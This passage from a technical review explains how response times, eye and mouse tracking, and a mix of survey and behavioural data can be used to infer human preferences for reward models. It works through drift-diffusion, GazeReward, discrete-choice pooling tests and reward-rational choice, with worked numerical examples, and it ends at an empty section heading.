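Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich tested whether response times reveal preferences in 2019, using experiments on risky choices, delayed payments and sharing money. Even when every participant had chosen the same option, the researchers could predict their choices in other problems by ranking them by response time. Response times also helped predict whether a participant would make the same choice when she faced the same problem again. The researchers were able to estimate individual preferences from response times alone.

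Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer (2021) used response times to solve a theoretical problem with random utility models. These models require an assumption about the shape of the distribution of random errors, and the wrong assumption can lead to the wrong conclusion. Someone might pick A 60% of the time because it seems slightly better on most days, and B 40% of the time because it seems far better on the others. B could then have the higher average utility even though they pick A more often.

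The test assumes that people decide faster when the difference in utility they perceive at that moment is larger. The researcher compares how many times A and B have been chosen by each point in time. If A is never behind, it has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the error distribution. In the example, the choices of B come first, so the researcher should not rely on the 60%.

### Estimating utilities from choices and times

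Shen Li's team applied the drift-diffusion model to a *bandit* problem, in which a system chooses which questions to ask and learns from the answers. Their system must find a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of her time. They model utility as a weighted sum of known features. For each pair of options, the system divides her average choice by her average decision time, then fits the weights to these ratios by linear regression.

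The researchers tested the system on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to simulate that person's answers to the system's questions. Using response times consistently reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, so the tests measure how much response times help when the model is right.

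Shen Li and colleagues also tried a choice-only system that concentrated on near ties, and it did worse than the choice-only system that did not. In the drift-diffusion model, people take three times as long over a near tie as over a pair with r = 3. Researchers who count only labels overlook this extra time, which matters to a developer who pays annotators by the hour.

Datasets for reward models rarely contain enough repeated judgements of a pair to calculate its average response time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train a second model to predict the average time from the two options. The simplest method then fits a reward gap r so that r multiplied by the predicted time is as close as possible to the recorded choices. Any error in the predicted time therefore causes an error in the estimated reward. If the true r is 3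 and the mean time is 0.33, but the second model predicts 0.40, the estimate of r falls to about 2.5.

Their *orthogonal loss* corrects for most of this error. It uses a rough first estimate of r, which can come from the choices alone, and finds the new r that minimises the average of

(Y − r_rough × (T − t) − r × t)²

where t is the predicted time. If the predictions are too high, the actual times fall below them on average, and the middle term compensates. In the example, a rough estimate of 2.5 leads to a new estimate of 2.9. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and in the rough estimate, so it is small if both are fairly small.

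For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while that of their own estimate grows only linearly. The variance is the square of the typical error. Their formulas give the following comparison for a single pair that people judge many times:

| r | Chance of choosing A | Choices without timings that are as informative as 100 with timings |
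|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 75% | 121 |
| 1 | 88% | 181 |
| 3 | 99.75% | about 3,400 |
| 4 | 99.97% | about 18,600 |

Timings therefore help most with pairs where people almost always make the same choice. If everyone had the same preference, perfect timings would reduce the number of labels needed by less than a fifth for a three-to-one split like the one over the South African answers. But the size of a large gap can still matter. For example, annotators may almost always reject both a medical error and a clumsy sentence, even though the medical error is worse.

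Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the choices and response times, even in their test on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of AI-generated images, where an existing reward model supplied the utilities. In one test with 2,000 simulated pairs, the average squared error in the learned rewards was 18.4 with choices alone, 12.3 with the simplest timing method and 9.8 with the orthogonal loss. However, the two timing methods were about equally good at picking the better option.

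### People with different preferences

Response times can also show when a minority has stronger preferences than the majority. In the earlier example, 70% of users favour A by 1 in Bradley-Terry units and 30% favour B by 3, so users choose A more often even though B has the higher average utility. The drift-diffusion model predicts a mean time of 0.92 for choices of A and 0.73 for choices of B. If every user favoured A very slightly, both means would be about 1.0.

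The simple ratio of average choice to average time does not work for such a mixed group. It gives +0.06, in A's favour, whereas the true average of r is −0.10. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by giving each answer a weight that depends on how long it took. With the boundaries at +1 and −1, some of the weights are:

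| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Choosing A adds the answer's weight to the total, and choosing B subtracts it. The researchers prove that the average over many answers approaches the average preference, whatever the mix of people. This works even if each person answers only once and anonymously, so developers would not need to question the same people repeatedly, as they must when using choices alone. On synthetic data and a dataset of real choices between earlier and later payments, the method did about as well as a version that was given the boundary in advance. An estimate from choices alone remained biased regardless of the amount of data.

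The weights also make the method sensitive to careless answers. A click after 0.1 units of time counts more than 50 times as much as one after 1 unit. Random clicks add a lot of noise but cancel out on average, while a habit of quickly choosing the longer answer biases the results. Echenique and colleagues also assume in their main results that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide. If the people who favour B are merely hasty, the method will overstate how much they care. It estimates the shared evidence threshold mainly from the fastest responses, which are also the most likely to be accidental clicks.

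Response times may also help a model adapt to a new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, gave a language model a few of a person's choices and had it predict that person's next choice without retraining. In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in its training data. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

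Sun and colleagues then used real response times from 42 people who chose between food lotteries, each of which gave them one of two foods at random. With 16 earlier choices to learn from, response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63.1% to 70.5%. They call adapting to new people from choices alone fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer model. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough of their choices if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The food experiment is therefore better evidence that response times are useful than that they are necessary.

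### Reading time

People can take in two foods or two sums of money at a glance, but an annotator has to read both answers before she can compare them fully. Psychologists use *non-decision time* to mean the part of a response time spent on things other than deciding, such as taking in the options and pressing a button. The methods above need the decision time alone, so they generally subtract a constant delay or assume there is none.

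Shen Li's team found that leaving the delay in the response times made little difference to their system. This makes sense if the delay is the same for every question, because the delay then makes strong preferences look weaker without changing their order. With an uncorrected delay of 1, for example, r values of 3 and 4 appear as 0.75 and 0.80. The system can still identify the best option, but a reward model trained on these values would greatly understate large differences.

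Sawarni and colleagues claim that a small error in the delay has only a second-order effect on their estimate, but their argument seems to have a gap. If the delay they subtract is 0.1 too small, both the recorded times and the predicted times are 0.1 too high. The correction in the orthogonal loss depends on the difference between the two, so it does not change. With r = 3, the estimate falls to 2.3.

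A delay that varies from pair to pair is worse, because it can change the order of the preferences. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. If an annotator who has read two answers needs another ten seconds to decide a near tie, she would need 3.3 seconds when r is 3 and 2.5 seconds when r is 4, a difference of 0.8 seconds. At four words a second, two 200-word answers take 100 seconds to read, and four extra words would add one second, enough to hide the difference.

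A developer can adjust response times for the length of the text, but adjusting for difficult sentences or interruptions is harder. Annotators can also start deciding before they finish reading. An annotator who knows who the South African president is may stop reading as soon as she sees the wrong name, "Jacob Zuma", but a subtle error may keep her reading to the end. Her quick choice indicates a clear preference, but the formulas used for choices between simple options do not describe how she reached it.

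### Tests on comparisons of text

*ResponseRank* assumes only that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as one annotator's judgements or pairs of similar complexity. The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It does not compare a slow reader's times with a fast reader's or assume that halving the time means doubling the preference.

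In simulations where the groups differed in speed, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as much data. Comparison with a control that used shuffled response times showed that the gain came from the timings rather than the training method.

The closest test on real text used MultiPref, a dataset of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Response times did not work well there, which *ResponseRank* attributes to the dataset's complex annotation procedure. Agreement between annotators was a more useful sign of preference strength. A simpler task might give better results, but nobody has yet clearly shown that response times from people comparing long texts improve a reward model. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times.

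Developers also have to decide what a very fast answer means. The survey check treats an answer given after ten seconds as careless, while *ResponseRank* would treat it as one of the annotator's strongest preferences. Removing all fast answers would also discard those from annotators who noticed an obvious error in the first line. Shen Li's team recognise that attention varies among crowdworkers and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times.

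A cheaper check is to show annotators some pairs again with the order of the answers swapped, then compare each annotator's fast and slow choices on texts of similar length. If she repeats her fast choices more often than her slow ones, her speed probably reflects the strength of her preference. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass this or any other repeat check, so some of the pairs should have a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

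## Eye movements and mouse movements

Response time shows only how long an annotator spent on the whole comparison. An annotator who takes a minute to choose between two answers may have read both carefully, or read one twice and skipped the other. A record of where she looked and how she moved the mouse can help distinguish these cases.

### Recording gaze and mouse movements

A reader's eyes move in jumps, called *saccades*, with a short pause after each one. The pauses are *fixations*, and readers take in new text almost entirely during them. Researchers use the fixations to calculate several measures for each word:

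- *first fixation duration*, the length of the first pause on the word;
- *number of fixations*, which counts every pause on it;
- *total reading time*, the sum of those pauses;
- *go-past time*, the time from first reaching the word until the eyes move on to its right, including any re-reading of earlier words.

People can read a word without fixating on it. Those who read from left to right take in 3 or 4 letters to the left of a fixation and 14 or 15 to the right, according to research cited by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*.

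Laboratory eye trackers are precise but still make errors. The one used in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 250 positions a second, with an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. That is accurate enough to show which of two pictures someone is looking at, but not always which line of text they are reading.

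Webcams are much cheaper than dedicated eye trackers and let researchers study people at home. After a short calibration, software such as WebGazer uses the camera image to estimate where a user is looking. Its accuracy depends on the camera and on how still the user's head is, so researchers often use large text and wide line spacing.

Mouse tracking needs no camera, and the browser can record the cursor's exact position. But the cursor can stay in one place while the user reads something else.

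### Looking longer at the chosen option

In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel published a study of how people look at food before choosing it. Participants first rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* describes how 39 of them then each chose 100 times between two snacks they had not rated negatively. According to *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, people more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both the same.

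Krajbich and colleagues explained this with a version of the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until the person decides. In their version, the option she is not looking at counts for less:

drift while looking at A = u_A − θ × u_B

drift while looking at B = θ × u_A − u_B

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose both snacks have a utility of 1 and θ is 0.3. The evidence drifts towards A at a rate of 0.7 while she looks at A, and towards B at the same rate while she looks at B. If she looks quickly back and forth but spends 60% of the time looking at A, the average drift is 0.14 towards A, and she chooses A about 57% of the time.

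People might instead look longer at A because they already prefer it. Unpleasant options help separate the two explanations. If both snacks have a utility of −1, the model predicts that looking longer at A lowers the chance of choosing it to 43%. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* reports that people choose unpleasant items less often when they look at them longer, which would be odd if they just looked longer at whatever they preferred.

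Experiments that control where people look also suggest that looking affects choice. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) found that directing people's attention shifted their answers to simple visual questions in the way the model predicted. But preference also affects gaze. In the monkey experiment in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, the monkeys tended to look first at the more valuable option. They were also more likely to choose an option they had looked at, even after the researchers allowed for its value.

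Where people look also depends on the question they are asked. In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value*, people rated the appearance of objects and later chose which of two was more "organic". They spent 35% of the time looking at the object they chose and 29% looking at the other, but their earlier ratings made no significant difference to how long they looked. Similarly, an annotator asked to pick the safer answer may look longer at that one even if she would rather use the other.

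These results suggest that if highlighting on a labelling screen makes one answer more eye-catching, that answer may win more votes for that reason alone.

### GazeReward

Few datasets record people's eye movements as they read chatbot answers, so *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used predicted gaze. Its method, GazeReward, starts with a model trained on recordings of people reading other English texts. This model predicts measures such as total reading time for each word of a prompt and answer. A small neural network then converts the predictions into a form that a reward model can combine with the text.

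The researchers tested GazeReward on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher. The figures with gaze are for the version that did best on each dataset.

| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with predicted gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
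| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Choosing the best of several versions by their test results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but every version beat the text-only model on both datasets. The paper also reports relative gains, so it lists the 9-point rise for Llama 3 8B on HelpSteer2 as 17%. Its largest relative gain, 47%, was on a third test, RewardBench, where Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. Much of this gain reflects how badly the text-only model did, since guessing would score about 50% on that test.

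The researchers used a model to predict gaze and did not record anyone reading these answers. The gaze model works from the same text as the reward model, so it cannot reveal anything about the annotator who made the choice. It may still help by supplying general knowledge about which words readers linger on, but the extra input could also improve training for reasons unrelated to reading. Developers could test this by shuffling the predicted times among the words. If accuracy stayed the same, knowledge of human reading would not explain the gain.

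Lee and colleagues changed the method to spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since readers take in more than the word they fixate on. With Llama 3 8B on OASST1, this raised accuracy, averaged over six training runs, from 69.2% to 74.8%. The best version spread the time further to the right than to the left, as human attention does. A version that spread it equally in both directions reached 74.2%, so this resemblance may not matter much.

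The original method's accuracy also varied more between runs in this test, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points compared with 1.3 for the new version. Part of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding bad runs. The original GazeReward study reported an average of three runs. With this much variation, such an average would have a standard error of almost 3 points, but the runs in that study varied much less.

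### Real gaze on chatbot answers

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded eye movements in a laboratory. Twenty-four people each read 30 prompts from OASST1, with two answers per prompt shown one at a time, and then said which answer they preferred. The tracker recorded where they were looking 60 times a second. Participants looked at a cross before each answer so that the researchers could measure the tracker's error and correct for it.

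People spent slightly more time on each word of the rejected answers and fixated on those words more often, with differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This seems to contradict the snack experiment, but people may look longer at a sentence because it is confusing. The preferred answers were also longer, and people may skim long answers, which would lower the time per word even if the total time is greater.

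Here, "preferred" and "rejected" refer to the original OASST1 labels, not the participants' own choices. The comparison therefore shows how people read answers that others had ranked higher or lower, not whether a reader's gaze predicts the reader's own preference.

The researchers also generated predicted gaze for the same answers, using one of the GazeReward study's two prediction models. The differences were smaller than in the real recordings, and the number of fixations did not differ significantly. For the pairs on which all three readers agreed, the real measures still differed significantly but none of the predicted ones did. Predicted gaze therefore seems to lose some of the information in real gaze.

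### Gaze while comparing images

Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 30 participants as they compared pairs of AI-generated images side by side. Each participant saw 60 pairs, each with the prompt that had produced it. They chose the image they preferred, which took 11 seconds on average, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

At first, participants divided their gaze about equally between the images. In the last second before they pressed a key, their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and by the end they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the *gaze cascade*.

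People chose the image they looked at last 76% of the time. Knowing the last image viewed is of little use to a developer, who will learn the choice a moment later. A model that used looking times, fixations and return visits, but not the last fixation, predicted the choice correctly 68% of the time. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to train reward models on gaze alone.

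Gaze may be more useful for estimating how sure people are. The number of times someone's eyes switched between the images identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "not high". People also switched more often per second when their confidence was low (0.38 times) than when it was high (0.31), so uncertain people didn't switch more just because they took longer.

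Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving less weight to choices where the annotator switched many times between the two answers, or getting a second opinion on those pairs. They did not test whether this improves a reward model. It may work less well for long texts, because an annotator who switches often may be carefully checking a fact.

### Webcam gaze and mouse paths in conversations

Chang and colleagues tested whether gaze and mouse movements can predict preferences outside the laboratory. Their dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 questions and answers from 59 workers on Mechanical Turk, along with their mouse paths and webcam estimates of their gaze. Workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. For 695 questions, they saw answers from two chatbots side by side and chose the better answer. For the rest, they saw one answer at a time.

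The website recorded her gaze and cursor positions about ten times a second. The researchers summarised these records as *features*, such as how long she spent on each answer and how far into it she got. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict her choice from these features and the lengths of the question and answers.

The table shows the results for the 695 pairs. The last column shows how much answer quality improved after the researchers trained chatbots on each set of preferences.

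| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Quality gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model using text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Random forest, all features | 61% | Not tested |
| Random forest, 50 best features | 64% | 0.19 |
| The same without mouse data | 61% | 0.11 |
| The same without gaze data | 63% | 0.35 |
| The workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

Predicting the workers' choices from the text alone worked little better than guessing, because the chatbots were all good enough that their answers seldom contained obvious errors. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. In OASST-ETC, people read rejected answers more slowly, but the two findings are compatible because someone may read each word of a bad answer slowly and give up halfway through.

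The 64% may be too high because the researchers selected the 50 features using all 695 pairs, including those held out to test each random forest. A feature that happened to match the choices in the test pairs was therefore more likely to be selected. The same problem affects the rows without mouse or gaze data. The 61% for all features avoids this problem, so it is the safer figure to compare with 55%.

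Removing mouse data lowered accuracy by about 3 points and removing gaze data lowered it by 1.5, which suggests that mouse data mattered more, but the difference is only about 12 of the 695 pairs. Some features covered the whole session, including when workers were marking their preference. The mouse data may therefore include movements that were part of choosing, which would be absent for users who aren't asked to choose.

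### Training chatbots on the predictions

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, scored their answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10 before and after. Scores rose by 0.35 when the predictions used mouse features, 0.19 with mouse and gaze, and 0.12 with text alone, each with a standard error of about 0.05. The models trained using mouse features also gave shorter answers than before DPO, so a scoring bias towards longer answers cannot explain their gain.

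The workers' actual choices produced a gain of only 0.11, which is surprising because the random forest's predictions of those choices were wrong more than a third of the time. Chang and colleagues point out that the random forest also produced confidence estimates, and that their training method gave more weight to confident predictions. The workers' choices had no such estimates, so the researchers trained on them with a different version of DPO. The predictions may also have been less affected by careless clicks, or GPT-4.1 mini may have favoured qualities that the workers did not particularly want.

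The researchers checked only part of this result with human judges. They took 30 questions and one of the eight models, Llama 3.2 3B, and asked two workers to judge each pair of answers from before and after training. They tested training on text and training on gaze and mouse data together, but not training on mouse data alone, which had done best. The average overall score rose by 0.38 points after training on gaze and mouse data. After training on text, it fell by 0.41 points according to one table in the paper and 0.05 according to another.

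This supports the use of behavioural signals but raises doubts about the automatic judge, GPT-4.1 mini. On the full set of 300 questions, its scores showed a larger gain for Llama 3.2 3B from text (0.54) than from gaze and mouse (0.38), the opposite of the workers' ranking. Its scores correlated with an individual worker's at 0.36 or 0.50, depending on the training method, while two workers' scores correlated at 0.35 or 0.25. The judge agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, but neither agreement was strong.

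### Using these signals in practice

Unlike an ordinary reward model, one that needs gaze or mouse data can score an answer only after someone has read it. In standard RLHF, a person would have to read every answer the chatbot writes during training. Chang and colleagues avoided this by predicting preferences for a fixed set of answers and then training on those predictions. A developer could also use the predictions to train a text-only reward model, but would need new readers whenever the chatbot's answers changed substantially.

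The signals also mean different things on different screens. In IFLLM, the cursor followed the eyes closely when answers were medium or long, because users had to move it into the text box to scroll. When answers were short, it followed them only weakly, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Users read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. A reward model trained on one layout may therefore misinterpret the same behaviour on another, and phones usually have no cursor.

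People also read differently. Some of the workers read steadily to the end, others went back over earlier text, and a few hardly read the answer. Spending little time on an answer may therefore be normal for one person and a sign of dislike in another. Comparing two answers that the same person reads side by side partly avoids this problem.

Most chatbots, however, show one answer at a time. Chang and colleagues' model explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers on a five-point scale. It did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer or the previous one, with 63% accuracy on 248 comparisons.

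### Consent and privacy

Participants in the OASST-ETC, image and IFLLM studies agreed to be recorded, and the researchers anonymised the data. The IFLLM team kept no video. Ordinary users may not know that a company is recording such data. Users press a thumbs-up button to give an opinion, but they don't choose to report every sentence their eyes linger on. If a user spends a long time on a paragraph about depression, the record may reveal a concern she never typed.

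Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that companies could secretly infer people's preferences from their gaze and manipulate them. They argue that such uses require explicit consent and clear disclosure. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. The risk is greater for mouse movements, because browsers require a website to get the user's permission to turn on her camera but not to record her cursor.

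Predicted gaze avoids recording chatbot users, but it contains no information about what a particular user prefers. Developers could also reduce the risk by storing less. Many of the most useful features in IFLLM were simple totals, such as the time spent on each answer. After asking the user for permission, a developer could calculate these totals on her device and discard the detailed path.

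## Combining kinds of evidence

A developer may want to infer one set of preferences from survey responses, annotators' comparisons and a log of which answers users copied. Economists who forecast travel had a similar problem. Records of past trips can't show how many people would take a train that doesn't run yet. Economists can ask about such a train in a survey, but answering doesn't commit anyone to buying a ticket.

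### Joint estimation from stated and revealed choices

In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a way to fit one model to both kinds of data. It assumes that people have the same tastes in the survey as in real life, but that the random error in their choices may differ in size. For two chatbot answers that differ in accuracy and brevity, the model is:

log-odds in real choices = a × difference in accuracy + b × difference in brevity

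log-odds in the survey = m × (a × difference in accuracy + b × difference in brevity)

Here a and b are the tastes, and m is the *scale* of the survey relative to real choices. If the random error is twice as large in the survey, m is 0.5 and every survey coefficient is half as large. A computer finds the values of a, b and m that make the recorded choices from both sources most probable.

Surveys and behaviour logs can each make up for a weakness in the other. If the accurate answers in a chatbot's logs are nearly always long, researchers cannot tell from the logs whether users prefer accuracy or length, but a survey can vary the two independently. The logs show how people choose when they are going to use the answer.

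Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test of the shared-tastes assumption in 1993. Suppose a developer fits a separate model to each source and gets these coefficients:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Accuracy ÷ brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Behaviour | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Behaviour, if only the scale differed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

A difference in scale multiplies both coefficients by the same number, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. Here the ratio falls from 2 to 0.67, and no single number can halve one coefficient while raising the other by half. The developer should therefore not pool the two sources, unless the estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the difference. The test checks for this by comparing how well the models fit:

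test statistic = 2 × (fit of the survey model + fit of the behaviour model − fit of the joint model)

The fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the recorded choices. With two shared coefficients, a statistic above 3.84 rejects pooling at the usual 5% level. If each coefficient in the example has a standard error of 0.1, the statistic is about 19, which clearly rejects pooling. If the standard errors are 0.25, it is only about 3, and the developer would need more data to tell whether tastes differ.

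A developer who pooled the data anyway would estimate that accuracy matters about 1.3 times as much as brevity, which matches neither what users said nor what they did. Comparing the coefficients without allowing for scale leads to the opposite mistake. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, warn researchers to rule out a difference in error size before concluding that two sources reveal different tastes.

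### A railway forecast

*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) applied the method for a Japanese rail operator. Four of the 26 daily trains on one route had high-grade carriages, and the operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers would switch to rail if it ran more of these trains. This could not be estimated from past trips alone, because the high-grade trains cost the same as the others and were always full. The researchers therefore combined travellers' actual trips with their answers about imaginary timetables. They predicted that running 13 high-grade trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%.

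The estimated scale was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so there was no sign that the survey answers were noisier than the real choices. But the two sources gave different values of time. Business travellers' actual trips implied that an hour saved was worth about 1,500 yen, their survey answers implied 400, and the joint model gave 560.

Morikawa and colleagues did not report a test of whether tastes were the same in both datasets. Their published log-likelihoods give a statistic of 14.3, well above the threshold of 7.8 for the number of coefficients they pooled, so the test would have rejected their joint model. That result probably overstates the conflict, because the bus and car passengers surveyed each answered up to four questions, and *Combining RP and SP data* points out that the usual method treats repeated answers from one person as independent.

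If the test fails, a developer can still use both sources by estimating separate coefficients for the tastes that differ and pooling the rest. Morikawa and colleagues did this for people's general liking for trains and buses, which differed between the sources. They used the values from actual trips in their forecast.

### How much noisier surveys are

Knowing the scale in advance would be convenient. In an addendum to the review of hypothetical bias by Murphy and colleagues, Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) collected 71 comparisons between real and hypothetical valuations. On average, the standard deviation of the real amounts was about 0.6 times that of the hypothetical ones. If random error shrank by the same factor, coefficients from real choices would be about 1.7 (1/0.6) times those from surveys.

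But the figure of 0.6 describes the whole spread of amounts, which includes lasting differences between people as well as random error. It also partly reflects hypothetical bias, since someone who doubles every amount she states doubles the spread too. The scale in a joint model depends on the error that the model can't explain. Only 16 of the comparisons measured this error, with an average ratio of 0.90 and a median of 0.82. A ratio of 0.90 would make real coefficients only about 1.1 times as large. The 16 ratios ranged from 0.45 to 1.85, so a developer should estimate the scale from her own data.

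In the accuracy and brevity example, dividing the survey coefficients by either figure does not make them match the coefficients from users' behaviour. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.0 and 1.0, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1.3 and 0.7, whereas behaviour gave 0.6 and 0.9.

### When two sources agree and are both wrong

Data on real choices can bias a model's estimates because people respond to things that the researcher has not recorded. Car buyers care about styling, for example, and if stylish cars cost more, a model that leaves out styling will underestimate how much buyers dislike a high price. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, simulated car markets with this problem to test whether adding survey data would fix it. Sometimes it did, but in other cases the estimates from the combined data were far from the true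 tastes.

The test did not always detect bias. If the survey and market data are biased in the same direction by about the same amount, their coefficients match and the data pass the test for pooling. For a chatbot, this could happen if people overstate in a survey how much they value accuracy, and the accurate answers in the logs also happen to be better formatted. Both estimates of the value of accuracy would then be too high.

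The test can also wrongly reject pooling when everyone chose from the same few options, as buyers in a car market do. A developer with a million votes on the same 20 pairs of answers has a similar problem. The developer can estimate very precisely how often people prefer one answer to the other in each pair, but any unrecorded quality of a single answer can distort the coefficients.

### Treating every kind of feedback as a choice

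Surveys and purchases both consist of choices, so economists can use the same formula for both. Users also correct a system, show it what to do or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices too. To interpret a piece of feedback, a developer has to specify the options the person could have picked and the behaviour that each option leads to. The chance that the person picks option c is then

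P(c) = exp(β × reward of c's outcome) / sum of exp(β × reward of the outcome) over all the options

This is the multinomial logit formula with an added number β, which measures how reliably the person picks the best option and does the same work as the scale in a joint model. The kinds of feedback differ mainly in their options:

| Feedback | Options | Outcome of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
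| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour she picks |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have done | What she does |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's path, adjusted to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and its owner switches it off. Letting the robot finish is worth 2 to her if she doesn't mind about the rug and −1 if she does. Stopping is worth 0 either way. With β at 1, an owner who doesn't mind would switch the robot off 12% of the time, and one who minds would switch it off 73% of the time. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the chance that she minds is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

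Later she compares two routes and prefers the one around the rug. If that route is worth 1 to her, the formula gives this choice a probability of 27% if she doesn't mind about the rug and 88% if she does. The robot multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence:

0.73 × 0.88 / (0.73 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.27) = 95%

The multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given what she wants. If she avoided the rug both times because she wrongly believed it was wet, the robot has counted one mistake twice. The result also depends on β. If people often hit the switch by accident and β for switching off is only 0.25, the switch alone raises the chance that she minds to 60% rather than 86%.

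A wrong list of options can be worse than a wrong β. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk for feedback such as demonstrations, where nobody observes the options. A user who closes a chatbot may be choosing to leave rather than read on. But if her train has just arrived, reading on was not an option, and her exit is not evidence of what she thought of the answer.

The kind of feedback a person chooses to give can also reveal what they want. An owner who switches a robot off when she could have nudged it aside probably thinks a small correction would not have been enough. A developer can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for next by calculating the expected information gain of each. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the system knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

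### Experiments with mixed feedback

*MAVRL* (2026) compares four kinds of feedback in a grid world, a simple game in which a player moves between squares. Demonstrations determined the rewards along the expert's path but left most other squares uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave a high reward to squares that players merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal and little else, and stop signals identified the squares to avoid. A model trained on all four closely recovered the true rewards.

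The benefit is less consistent in larger tasks. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for ten tasks, such as running and motorway driving, by calculating how someone who knew the true rewards would respond. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and then averaged the models' predictions. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Averaging separately trained models is a weaker method than joint estimation because it does not let one kind of feedback resolve uncertainty left by another.

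Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, trained one reward model on good demonstrations, bad demonstrations and comparisons together. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than anything the system has done so far, and a bad demonstration as worse. In four simulated tasks it clearly beat the common practice of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. They also varied the mixture while keeping the total amount of feedback about the same. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in a third, and all three kinds of feedback in the fourth.

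The experiments by Metz and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues used only simulated feedback. The ratings, comparisons and demonstrations all derived from one reward function, so the assumption that they reflected the same tastes was true by design. People may be less consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students priced one bet higher but chose the other, and pooling their prices with their choices would have hidden this. Before combining people's ratings with their comparisons, a developer should use the economists' test to check whether both reflect the same tastes.

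### Correcting a model's judgements with human ones

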